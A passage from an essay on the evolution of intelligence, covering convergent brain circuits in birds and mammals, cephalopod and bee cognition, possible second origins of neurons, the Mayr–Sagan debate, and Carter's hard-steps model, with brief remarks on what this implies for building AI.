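Karten relied on the wiring of adult brains, and Puelles on where the brain's parts form in the embryo. Neither kind of evidence is decisive, because the same wiring can evolve twice and the way an inherited structure develops can change. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that used newer methods to compare individual cells.

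### Similar circuits from different cells

In the first study, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out when each part of the circuit forms. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles.) They injected chick and gecko embryos at early, middle and late stages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which marks the neurons born around that time. They then compared the order in which neurons formed with the known order in mice.

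In the mouse cortex, a neuron's birth date largely predicts its role, and the last neurons to form combine signals. In the chick's DVR, the first neurons to form received sensory signals, and the last ones didn't join the circuit at the level the team examined. The chick's hyperpallium grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex, but neurons born on day 6 and neurons born on day 8 each ended up in all three parts of the circuit.

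The gecko's DVR formed in much the same order as the chick's, while its upper cortex began with output neurons, as a mouse's does. The team had only two or three gecko embryos for each stage, too few for statistical tests.

The team also sequenced RNA from single cells, which shows which genes each cell is using. They compared 3,123 chick neurons with an equal number drawn from 3,634 mouse neurons, all born early in development, and used software to group the cells by similarity. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, mostly grouped by species. In four of their six groups, more than 85 percent of the cells came from one species. Inhibitory neurons, which damp signals down, mixed across species, and none of their four groups exceeded that 85 percent mark.

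The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), produced a much larger atlas of the chicken brain. The preprint describes 91,829 cells from the adult pallium and 142,429 from eight stages of development, and compares them with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear match in the mouse. So did excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in the claustrum, a thin structure beneath the mammalian cortex. Excitatory neurons in most other regions had changed a great deal.

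Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within a single animal. The hyperpallium and the main part of the DVR develop from different regions of the embryo and contain mostly different cells until shortly before hatching. In the adult chicken, several of their neuron types are almost indistinguishable. The team suspects that sensory input after hatching completes the convergence. If cells with different origins can become this similar in one bird, a resemblance between a bird's neurons and a mammal's doesn't prove that both inherited it from a common ancestor.

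The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA where proteins bind to switch genes on. Each type of cell has a characteristic pattern of binding sites in its enhancers. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize a cell's type from these sequences alone, two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data.

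When the team gave chicken DNA to the mouse and human networks, the networks identified most non-neuronal cells correctly and sorted neurons into the right broad classes. This was possible only because chickens and mammals still share many binding patterns after more than 300 million years of separate evolution. For one enhancer, active in the brain's immune cells, all five networks identified the same binding sites, and laboratory mutations confirmed that these sites mattered. The patterns were also very similar for inhibitory neurons, but less so for excitatory ones. Among excitatory neurons, those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex most closely matched those in the mesopallium, a region in the upper part of the DVR.

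### How independent is that?

Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution, thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the first study and helped lead the second, said that both men were right.

In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the first study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is apt, but it also limits the conclusion, because birds and bats evolved wings separately from a forelimb that already had bones, muscles and nerves. Likewise, birds and mammals both started with a pallium, inhibitory neurons, a hippocampus and much of the DNA that controls them. If any of these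 was a rare accident, both groups benefited from the same accident.

Calling these circuits "independent" also depends on a disputed rule for deciding what was inherited from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count a circuit as inherited only if its development matches across species. They support this with their earlier finding that the cerebellum develops in the same order across amniotes. Other biologists would count cells with the same gene activity as inherited even if they develop differently. According to *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, the conflict between models of forebrain evolution remains unresolved, and many cell types have survived large changes in anatomy. Puelles's argument relies on the basic divisions of the pallium, but *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles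 reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that biologists disagree about how many there are.

The birds in the studies were chickens, and the circuits that Rueda-Alaña and colleagues dated process sights and sounds, although headlines about the studies said that intelligence had evolved twice. The abilities that make ravens interesting probably depend more on other brain areas. *Conscious birds* describes layers and columns in the bird pallium that resemble those of the mammalian cortex, but only in the sensory areas.

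A simpler reason to think that high intelligence came later than the common ancestor is that reptiles have far fewer neurons than birds or mammals of the same size. In 2022 Kristina Kverková and colleagues compared all three groups and concluded that neuron counts had jumped separately in early birds and early mammals, then again in the group that includes crows and parrots and in the group that includes monkeys and apes. So even if the ancestor had the basic circuit, it probably wasn't nearly as intelligent as a raven.

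Birds and mammals may also have evolved some of the same solutions. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features of clever birds' brains that evolved separately in mammals: many neurons that combine information, an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, a rich supply of dopamine to the areas that combine information, and similar activity during short-term memory. Complex cognition may be hard to achieve without these features, but they evolved at least twice.

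### Octopuses, cuttlefish and bees

Cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are much more distant relatives. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) estimates that they have evolved separately for more than 500 million years. An octopus's brain surrounds its oesophagus and has over 30 lobes. The vertical lobe, which is important for learning and memory, has more than 25 million neurons.

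In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues let six cuttlefish choose between eating a piece of king prawn immediately and waiting for a door to open so they could eat a live grass shrimp, which they preferred. The cuttlefish waited 50 to 130 seconds for the shrimp. They ate the prawn when the shrimp stayed out of reach no matter how long they waited, so they weren't just ignoring the prawn. Those that waited longest tended to do best on a separate learning test.

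Schnell and another team tested memory in 24 cuttlefish the same year. The animals learned that prawn was available again after one hour but shrimp only after three. Each day the researchers put the two foods in new places. After one hour the cuttlefish tended to go to the prawn's place, and after three hours to the shrimp's, so they must have kept track of what they had eaten, where, and how long ago. Old cuttlefish did as well as young ones.

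Researchers call this memory "episodic-like" because cuttlefish cannot report what remembering feels like. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, explain that human episodic memory includes a sense of reliving an event from one's own past. A cuttlefish could pass the test without reliving anything, by combining a memory of today's feeding places with a sense of how much time has gone by. Pendleton and Clayton consider it an open question whether corvids and cephalopods evolved these abilities in response to similar pressures.

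The cephalopod brain evolved more independently than the bird brain did, though not completely so. Octopuses share their basic set of neuronal genes with many other invertebrates, and squid embryos, like vertebrates, also use the eye gene PAX6 in the front of the brain.

Other genetic features of cephalopods are new. O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann (2018) report in *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* that two gene families have expanded enormously in the octopus, one of them important for connecting neurons. Biologists had previously seen such expansions only in vertebrates. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish also edit the RNA messages from more than half of their genes before using them to make proteins, while humans edit only a handful.

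Bees descend from the same distant ancestor and have about a million neurons. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Bees that had watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls often moved the nearest one instead, even if it was a different colour, so they had learned more than a set of movements. This is a long way from ape-like cognition, though, and impressive behaviour on one task may need only a very small brain.

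Shigeno and colleagues count more than five times that animals evolved a central nervous system from scattered nerve cells. They also mention that the common ancestor of these animals may already have had some higher brain centres, which its simpler descendants lost. If so, octopuses, bees and people inherited some of the brain structure they seem to have evolved independently.

### Did neurons evolve twice?

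If neurons evolved more than once, even this ancestor's main advantage would look less like luck. The best candidates for a second origin are comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs.

Comb jellies have neurons but sponges don't, so the case for neurons having evolved more than once depends largely on which group split from the other animals first. If sponges split first, neurons could have evolved once, after the split. If comb jellies split first, either neurons evolved once and sponges lost them, or they evolved separately in comb jellies and in the ancestors of other animals with neurons.

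In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued for two origins of nervous systems. They had sequenced a comb jelly's genome, which lacked many of the genes other animals use in their neurons. Comb jellies also didn't seem to use common chemical messengers such as serotonin and dopamine. In 2018 Shigeno and colleagues wrote that new evidence supported more than one origin.

Two results in 2023 further supported this view. Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared which genes sit together on chromosomes and concluded that comb jellies had split off first. Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that many neurons in a young comb jelly's nerve net are fused into one continuous network, whereas other animals' neurons usually meet at junctions called synapses. In 2025, however, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King analysed a large set of gene sequences and again concluded that sponges had split off first.

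Even a firm family tree wouldn't settle whether neurons evolved more than once, since sponges could have lost them. Placozoans, tiny flat animals without neurons, have cells that release small protein messengers and use some of the same genes as neurons do. An intermediate possibility is that early animals had cells like these, which later became neurons once or several times. For now, a second origin of neurons is a real possibility, but too uncertain to rely on much. If neurons did evolve separately in comb jellies, they never led to anything like a brain there.

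### Do the tests measure the same thing?

Comparing species by their test scores means assuming that animals with the same score have the same ability. The mirror test illustrates the problem with this assumption. A researcher puts a mark on an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether the animal uses the mirror to inspect the mark. Great apes, two dolphins and one of three Asian elephants have passed. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Either these fish recognize themselves, or animals can pass the test in a simpler way.

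Tests of self-control have a similar weakness. In one popular version, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then switch to a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to the end instead of bumping into the side. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues gave this test and a related one to 36 species and found that those with larger brains did better. Two years later, Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens did as well as chimpanzees, despite having smaller brains. But Jayden van Horik and colleagues found that pheasants with more experience of transparent barriers did better. Some differences between species may therefore reflect what the animals had seen before.

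A broad set of tests is more convincing evidence of general intelligence than any single test. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues tested eight young ravens on quantity, cause and effect, and social understanding, using tasks adapted from a set that other researchers had given to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as the adult apes on most of the tests, though not on those of spatial memory. Eight hand-raised ravens are a small sample, and the researchers had to change some tasks so that the birds could do them with their beaks. Still, one trained habit can't easily explain such a range of results.

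### What the repeated origins count against

The cleverness of crows, parrots, elephants and dolphins is good evidence that evolving crow-like cognition from a simple nervous system is not extremely hard, at least for animals that start with a vertebrate brain. If evolution managed this on only one planet in a million, it would be a remarkable coincidence to find such cognition outside our own line of descent.

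The evidence is weaker for the whole path from the first simple nervous systems to complex cognition, because the animals whose cognition evolved most independently of ours are also the least like us cognitively. Crows and parrots come closest to apes, but their lineages started with a pallium and many of the same kinds of cells. Cephalopods started with much less, but the experiments on them show patience and a good memory for meals, not the range of skills that Pika and colleagues tested in ravens. If evolving something like the pallium was the hard part, birds and mammals both inherited it, and octopuses may not have evolved an equivalent.

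None of these animals provides evidence about how much luck was involved in earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells or of neurons, because those steps happened in ancestors they share with us.

A type of brain that supports crow-level cognition also won't necessarily scale to human-level cognition. Herculano-Houzel found that larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so each added neuron takes up more space. She calculated that a rodent brain with as many neurons as a human's would weigh about 35 kilograms. Primate brains can add neurons with much less extra bulk. A rat and a small monkey might therefore do equally well on a test, even though only the monkey's type of brain could reach a human number of neurons at a practical size.

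Octopuses face a different limit because they, like other cephalopods, lack myelin, the fatty coating that speeds up signals in many vertebrate nerve fibres. Cephalopods make some fibres very thick instead. Without myelin, signal speed increases only with the square root of a fibre's width, so doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as wide. A large, fast octopus brain would therefore need a great deal of room for its nerve fibres.

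Birds seem better placed. At a raven's neuron density, a brain as heavy as a human's would hold over 200 billion neurons. But that brain would be a hundred times as heavy as a raven's, and in most groups of mammals, neurons become less densely packed as brains grow. Extra weight also makes flight harder, and no living bird has a brain anywhere near 100 grams, so nobody knows whether a bird's brain design would still work at that size.

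## Human-level intelligence, which evolved once

Many animals learn from one another, but their traditions rarely build up. People keep the improvements that earlier generations made and add their own, so a student can learn calculus without inventing it. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) treats this cumulative culture as the minimum requirement for a technological civilization. New Caledonian crows may have the beginnings of it, because their tool designs vary from place to place in ways that suggest stepwise improvement, but theirs doesn't seem to be open-ended. No other living species has a language like ours, in which speakers can put phrases inside phrases and discuss things that are absent or imaginary. The repeated evolution of crow-like cognition doesn't show how hard it was to get from that level to human intelligence.

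### One species in 50 billion

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr argued that human-level intelligence is so improbable that searching for alien civilizations is hopeless. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one of them founded a civilization. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. Mayr could think of only two explanations for the rarity of high intelligence: either natural selection doesn't favour it, or it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire.

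The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that the search was for anything able to build a radio telescope, however unlike a person. Each route to such a creature might be improbable, but there could be many routes. Sagan also thought Mayr was using Earth's history selectively. If Earth is a fair sample, planets with life tend to produce a technological species well before their stars die. And Mayr can't apply his figure of one in 50 billion to other planets if one planet is too small a sample to generalize from.

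The optimistic half of Sagan's reply does not account for the observation selection effect, since nobody could have held this debate on a planet where no species had become technological. Mayr's figure also has a problem, because it is a rate per species and the question is about planets. Suppose each species has an independent chance of 1 in 50 billion of becoming technological. A planet with 50 billion species then has a chance of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of producing at least one technological species. If the chance per species were a million times lower, only about one such planet in a million would produce one, but its inhabitants would still count one success among 50 billion species, so Mayr's count fits both cases about equally well.

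Most of those species also had no realistic chance of evolving human-level intelligence. Mayr included bacteria, fungi and plants among the failures, and Sagan objected that our own ancestors were once single cells. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, answers that Mayr meant the lineages that split from ours, including bacteria that kept evolving for about three billion years without becoming intelligent. Lineweaver is right, but those lineages never evolved neurons, so their failure is evidence about earlier steps, such as evolving neurons in the first place.

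A better comparison would be with animals that already combined general intelligence, social life, tool use and culture. Mussini argues that such animals evolved surprisingly recently. Monkeys and apes reached this stage no earlier than about 25 million years ago, and the group that includes dolphins evolved its very large brains 15–20 million years ago. He concludes that humans are probably the first technological species on Earth but unlikely to be the last. His dates rely heavily on skull size, though, because behaviour rarely fossilizes.

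Sagan also saw a general trend toward intelligence in the fossil record. Lineweaver points out that anyone who picks a species for its most extreme feature and traces its ancestry will find a trend toward that feature. Elephants' ancestors had progressively longer noses, but nobody concludes that evolution favours long noses in general. Brains did grow relative to bodies in some lineages outside our own, such as birds and dolphins, which Lineweaver attributes to the genes and basic brain structures they share with us. Mussini notes that octopuses weaken this explanation, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no brain. Octopuses don't affect Lineweaver's point that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building anything. A large brain is evidently not enough to make an animal build things, at least if it lives underwater and has no hands.

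### Are isolated continents a fair test?

Lineweaver argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved separately on several continents. OpenMind's *Why Do Big Islands Give Rise to Such Unique Creatures* (2022) reports that he applies this argument to Australia, which has been separate from other continents for 55–100 million years. Evolution there produced kangaroos and platypuses, but no primates and nothing like a human. He says humans would not exist if Australia had been the only land on Earth.

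This is better evidence than Mayr's count, because people who evolved in Africa could have found a second technological species in Australia. But the absence of one is strong evidence only against a high success rate. If such species arose on an isolated continent once every 10 million years on average, at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in 60 million years would be *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25 percent. If the average wait were 100 million years, the chance would be *e*⁻⁰·⁶, or about 55 percent, and the chance of seeing none on any of three such continents would be about 17 percent.

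Even at a rate of one per 100 million years, a single continent would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing no technological species in a billion years. Lineweaver's continents are therefore evidence against the idea that technological species appear quickly wherever there are mammals, but we can't tell from them whether the evolution of such species is slow but nearly certain, or extremely rare.

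Human-level intelligence was also especially unlikely to evolve in Australia. The continent has only about 5 percent of the world's land, and Darwin argued, according to OpenMind, that small populations produce fewer helpful variations for selection to work on. Its mammals were mostly marsupials, so its history doesn't show what would happen to an isolated population of apes.

South America is a more informative case. It was an island for most of the past 60 million years, but monkeys arrived there early on. According to Mussini, capuchins and spider monkeys independently evolved brains as large for their bodies as those of most apes, and capuchins use tools. Isolation doesn't seem to prevent birds from evolving large brains either. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Island Birds Have Bigger Brains Than Their Mainland Counterparts* reports that, in one comparison, birds that evolved on islands had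 larger brains than their continental relatives. Clever animals have evolved repeatedly on separate landmasses, though none of these developed cumulative technology.

For the last step, to human-level intelligence, the fairest comparison is with the other great apes, which started with nearly everything our ancestors had. Chimpanzees and bonobos haven't taken that step in the six million years since their lineage split from ours, which shows that apes don't reliably evolve human-level intelligence in that time. But a handful of lineages is too few to show whether the odds were one in five or one in a million.

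### A short last stretch

According to one explanation, human intelligence is fairly unremarkable because people have ape brains with more neurons. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that a human brain has about as many cells as expected for a primate brain of its size, and a ratio of neurons to other cells similar to that in other primates. These findings suggest that human brains are built by the same rules as monkey brains.

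The genetic changes may have been modest too. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, reviews evidence that human brains grew large mainly because the fast growth of the fetal brain continued into infancy. When researchers changed the activity of a single gene, Pax6, in mouse embryos to resemble the human pattern, the embryos developed more of the cells that produce cortical neurons, as primates do. Lefebvre (2013) suggests that human brains may have grown partly through the same processes that enlarged the brains of clever birds and South American monkeys, rather than through anything special about apes.

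None of this shows that ability rises smoothly with the number of neurons. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative from Indonesia, had a brain smaller than a chimpanzee's, yet Arold notes that it made tools as advanced as those of relatives with brains three times as large. If the disputed count for pilot whales is right, they have more than twice as many cortical neurons as we do, but they have not developed technology. The last stretch of evolution toward human-level intelligence could also have been short without being easy, because even a very improbable change can happen quickly if it happens at all.

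Human brains had reached roughly their present size by about 300,000 years ago, but people started farming only about 12,000 years ago. Nearly all the technology that separates us from other apes accumulated without any large increase in brain size, so something other than brain growth must have driven it.

### Culture and language as a threshold

In 2018 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled the cultural brain hypothesis, which holds that larger brains evolve when they let animals store and use more of what they learn, alone or from others. In their model, brains and culture can drive each other's growth in a runaway process like the human one, but only under a narrow range of conditions, including accurate copying of others.

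A simple example shows why the accuracy of learning could create a threshold. Suppose people invent new skills by combining old ones, so that a group adds 5 percent to its stock of skills each generation. If children fail to learn 10 percent of what their parents knew, the stock shrinks by about 5 percent a generation, and the group never accumulates many skills. If they fail to learn only 1 percent, the stock grows by about 4 percent a generation and doubles in about 18 generations. A moderate improvement in learning can therefore turn a species with a few traditions into one with cumulative technology. This would explain why apes have so little technology even though they learn fairly well from each other.

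Another proposal locates the threshold in how the brain organizes its own work. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, distinguish five architectures by how information flows from the senses to action:

- Decentralized: jellyfish and their relatives have nerve nets that respond locally, without a brain.
- Centralized: in flatworms and nematodes, a simple brain combines signals from the senses and sends commands to the body.
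- Recurrent: in insects, later stages of processing feed back into earlier ones, which lets a signal persist as a short-term memory.
- Laminated: vertebrates and cephalopods have several such loops that work in parallel and affect one another.
- Reflective: human brains can represent their own flow of information and change it to suit the task.

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change may have begun as a more efficient way to do what animals could already do, and only later made new abilities possible. This avoids the mistake of explaining a change by benefits that came millions of years later. They take no position on whether reflection depended on language or the reverse. Their account puts crows, apes and octopuses in the same category, so in this respect an ape would be no closer to reflection than a crow. They offer the account as a possible history, and nobody has shown that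 the human brain made one distinct jump instead of many small ones.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) compare the origin of language with that of the genetic code. They call both "algorithmic bottlenecks". A change must meet three conditions to count as one. It must involve a code, in which symbols stand for something else, it must involve machinery that interprets the code, and the coded information must help to build or maintain that machinery. DNA meets the last condition because it contains instructions for the molecules that read it. The researchers argue that language meets it because language reshapes the thinking and cooperation of the people who keep it in use.

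These parts are hard to evolve one at a time because a code and its interpreter are each useless without the other. Prokopenko and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game called the Stag Hunt. Suppose a hunter who cooperates gets 4 units of food if their partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while one who hunts hares alone always gets 3. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 4*x* on average, which is more than 3 only when *x* is above 75 percent. A population above that threshold moves toward full cooperation, and one below it moves toward hunting hares alone. A new way of communicating could face the same problem, since it is useful only if enough others already understand it.

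From this, they conjecture that the path to language is narrow and that technological societies are therefore rare. The argument is a reason to think language could be hard to evolve, but it isn't an estimate of how hard. In the example above, if one person in five cooperates at random, about one in 13,000 groups of ten would have at least eight cooperators, enough to reach the threshold by chance. Over thousands of generations with many small groups, that might happen often. Groups of relatives who learn from one another would reach it more easily.

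Prokopenko and colleagues point out that birds and whales have more structured communication than people used to think. This fits their view that some species approach the threshold but fail to cross it, though it fits a gradual path just as well. Arold, by contrast, argues from similar evidence that songbirds learn their songs much as infants learn speech, and that other species could in principle evolve a language that supports human-like intelligence.

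The most pessimistic possibility is that language depended on a lucky combination of genes. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, note that the chance of getting a particular combination of *N* two-way choices is 2⁻ᴺ. With 30 genetic variants, each equally likely to be present or absent and none useful without the rest, the chance is about one in a billion. They also acknowledge the rival view that selection favoured language gradually, as it did eyes. The calculation wouldn't apply in that case. Biologists have not settled which view is right.

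### Why large brains might rarely pay

A human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass and uses 20 percent of its energy, according to Barron and colleagues. Gram for gram, it uses about twelve times as much energy as the rest of the body. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated that an ape living on raw food doesn't have enough hours in the day to feed both a very large body and a very large brain. They proposed that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking.

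Large brains also take a long time to grow. Mayr cites the palaeontologist Steven Stanley's suggestion that human ancestors had to stop living in trees first, so that mothers had their arms free to carry helpless infants. An animal that can support a large brain still has to benefit from the extra thinking, and many wouldn't. A honeybee, for example, can learn its way around after a few short flights.

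Arold doubts that physical demands explain why only one species reached our level. Animals can get more energy by finding richer food or digesting it better, and they can use less energy to move. Powered flight also requires drastic changes to the body, yet it evolved several times. Slow growth isn't unique to humans either. Mussini describes an extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily that had an exceptionally large brain for its body and matured as late as people do.

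Arold proposes instead that intelligence creates its own problems. Capuchin monkeys are inventive and highly social, but they also fight often, and other capuchins are their leading cause of death. On some islands in Thailand, macaques use stone tools to eat shellfish so efficiently that they are depleting the supply, which could eventually make the tools useless. These examples show that intelligence can harm the animals that have it, but not that the harm is usually great enough to stop larger brains from evolving, and both species still use their tools. Arold speculates that early humans avoided the worst of the conflict because they were thinly spread, at around ten people per 100 square kilometres, but many other animals live at low densities too.

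The drawbacks of large brains explain the rarity of human-level intelligence more convincingly when combined with culture. An animal that must work everything out for itself may soon reach a point where more neurons aren't worth the food they need. If it can learn hundreds of useful skills from others, the same neurons are worth much more. Most lineages would then stop at a moderate brain size, and the few that copied skills accurately enough could evolve larger brains.

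### Whether the first such species prevents others

Human-level intelligence may also look rarer than it is because the first species to reach it stops others from following. Mills and colleagues suggest that it could have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that humans then drove the others to extinction by taking over their way of life. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory, but researchers still debate whether our species caused their extinction.

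Sagan made a similar point about civilizations. The Aztecs never built radio telescopes, but we can't know whether they would have, because Spain destroyed their empire.

Even if Neanderthals were as intelligent as we are, they would hardly count as a second origin. They shared an ancestor with us less than a million years ago, and that ancestor already made stone tools and had a brain much larger than a chimpanzee's. Their intelligence would show that the last few hundred thousand years of human evolution were not a fluke, but it would show nothing about the five million years before that.

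Competition from humans also can't explain why no species evolved human-level intelligence earlier. Lineweaver asks who occupied the supposed niche for intelligence 500 million years ago. Mussini would answer that no animal then was close to being able to occupy it. Mills and colleagues observe that an earlier industrial species might have left few traces that geologists could recognize, but Mussini thinks such a species is unlikely to have existed because the necessary abilities evolved so recently.

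Competition may not be needed to explain why we are the only technological species today. If such species arose once every 100 million years on average, the chance of a second one appearing within 300,000 years of the first would be only about 0.3 percent.

### Starting from a crow or an ape

If human brains are simply enlarged ape brains, engineers who had built a system with an ape's general intelligence would be close to human level. The human cortex has only two to three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so they could try a larger version of the same design. Engineers with a crow-level system would need a bigger increase, because the human cortex has about thirteen times as many neurons as a raven's pallium, and they would have less reason to expect the design to work at that size.

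If culture or language was the threshold, making a system larger might not be enough to cross it. But engineers can train a system on human writing, as developers of language models already do, which gives it a working language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Prokopenko and colleagues distinguish a species' capacity for language from the chance that it will evolve language naturally. A coordination problem could therefore have made human intelligence very unlikely to evolve without making AI hard to build. It would still be an obstacle for anyone who tried to evolve intelligence without human data, although they could reward early attempts at communication that natural selection would not.

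Reflection might be harder to supply. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary computers can already modify their own programs, but a system would also need to know which changes to make.

The disadvantages of large brains matter much less to engineers, who can supply electricity and don't need every intermediate version to raise offspring. If those disadvantages are the main reason other animals didn't evolve human-level intelligence, it may be fairly easy to reach for anyone willing to supply the resources. If humans were merely the first to reach it, the fact that it evolved only once is almost no evidence of how difficult it is.

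In the worst case, human-level intelligence required a lucky combination of genes. Making an ape-level system larger might then achieve little, and re-running evolution from apes would nearly always fail. Even so, engineers would have an advantage over evolution, because they could study human brains to find out what the combination does.

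## The hard-steps model and its estimates

Comparisons with other living species can't show how much luck the last stage in the evolution of human-level intelligence took, but the timing of events in life's history provides some evidence. Intelligence arose late in Earth's habitable period, although observer selection didn't require it to. Life has had a little over four billion years on Earth, and until recently most climate models predicted that plants and animals could survive for about one billion more.

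In 1983 Brandon Carter took this near-match as a sign that intelligent life is very rare. If Earth stayed habitable forever, evolution would take some average time to produce a species like ours. As in Whitmire's argument about the origin of life, there is no reason to expect that average to be close to the time the Sun allows. Someone who knew nothing else might think it equally likely to fall in each of the fourteen tenfold ranges between a million and 10²⁰ years. Only one of those ranges, from 1 billion to 10 billion years, roughly matches the time available.

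Three of the other waits are shorter. If the typical wait were that short, intelligence would usually appear on young planets, and it would be surprising to find ourselves on an old one. The other ten are longer. With waits that long, nearly every planet would become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved, but on the rare planet where it appeared in time, the inhabitants would observe what we do. Our late arrival therefore makes the short waits implausible but not the long ones, and in this example the long ones outweigh the near-match by ten to one.

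That ratio comes directly from the range of waits she started with, and later versions of the argument have the same weakness. The reasoning also relies on SSA, since under SIA the long waits would lose most of their weight because they produce so few observers.

### Why the odds grow as a power of time

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, explains hard steps with dice. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy given time for hundreds of throws, but it is a hard step given time for only a dozen, because the chance is then about 24 percent. A hard step can therefore be anything from mildly unlikely to almost impossible in the time available.

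Suppose intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order. Once step *i* becomes possible, it happens at a constant low rate λᵢ, so the chance that it happens within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λᵢ*t*), which is close to λᵢ*t* when that number is small. If the order didn't matter, the chance that all *n* steps happen by time *t* would be the product of these chances. But *n* events can happen in *n*! different orders, all about equally likely, and only one of them is right. So

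P(finished by *t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ *tⁿ* / *n*!

A planet that stays habitable twice as long is therefore 2ⁿ times as likely to produce intelligence.

Now consider only the planets that succeed before their habitable time, *T*, runs out. The share of them that have finished by time *t* is the expression above divided by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. All the rates cancel, leaving

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

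The average finishing time is *nT*/(*n* + 1), so the average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1). Dropping *n* points at random on a line of length *T* gives the same result. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, which vary a lot in any one trial but all have the same average length.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, explain that a human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and that the expected wait for each one in a given cell is much longer than a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer. The frequency of cancer rises as a power of age, as the model predicts, and researchers sometimes use the exponent to infer the number of mutations. They can do this because they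 have data on millions of people, including some who never got cancer, whereas the only known case for planets is Earth, where intelligent life did evolve.

### What a successful run hides

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) uses an example in *The Great Filter* to show how little one success reveals about the difficulty of its steps. Someone has an hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds within the hour. In those attempts, the first two locks take 35 seconds and 4.5 minutes on average, close to their usual times. The third takes 12 minutes, and the last two take about 14 minutes each, with 14 minutes left over.

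Anyone who saw only the successful attempts couldn't tell the 10-hour lock from the 100-hour one. If the last lock took a million years to open on average, successful attempts would be almost 100 million times rarer, but the time spent on each lock in those attempts would hardly change.

The same is true of planets. If there are four hard steps, each with an expected wait of ten times the habitable period, the formula gives a success rate of about one planet in 240,000. If each wait is a million times the habitable period, the rate is about 4 in 10²⁶. On successful planets, the steps would have the same spread of dates in both cases. Timing can therefore help estimate the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, and an engineer who wanted to re-run evolution would need to know both.

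### Two worked examples

If the habitable period lasts 5.5 billion years and 4.4 billion have passed, four fifths of the time is gone. With *n* hard steps, a planet that completes them all within the period has a 0.8ⁿ chance of finishing by this point. For seven steps, that chance is 21 percent, the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. It falls to about 5 percent for 13 steps and about 2 in 10 billion for 100.

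So evolution cannot have passed through hundreds of separate improbable steps by luck. There were at most a handful of hard steps, and between them ordinary evolution must have been good enough to produce roughly the progress seen in the fossil record. Small numbers of hard steps are harder to exclude, because with a single hard step, a fifth of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as late as Earth did or later.

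The model can also show where the steps are likely to fall. Suppose there were four, and our own arrival was the last. The other three are then scattered at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them fell in the last 6 million years, since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, is

1 − (1 − 0.006/4.4)³

or about 0.4 percent. For the last 600 million years, roughly the period in which animals have had nervous systems on the later dates, it is about 36 percent. With seven steps instead of four, these figures rise to 0.8 percent and 59 percent.

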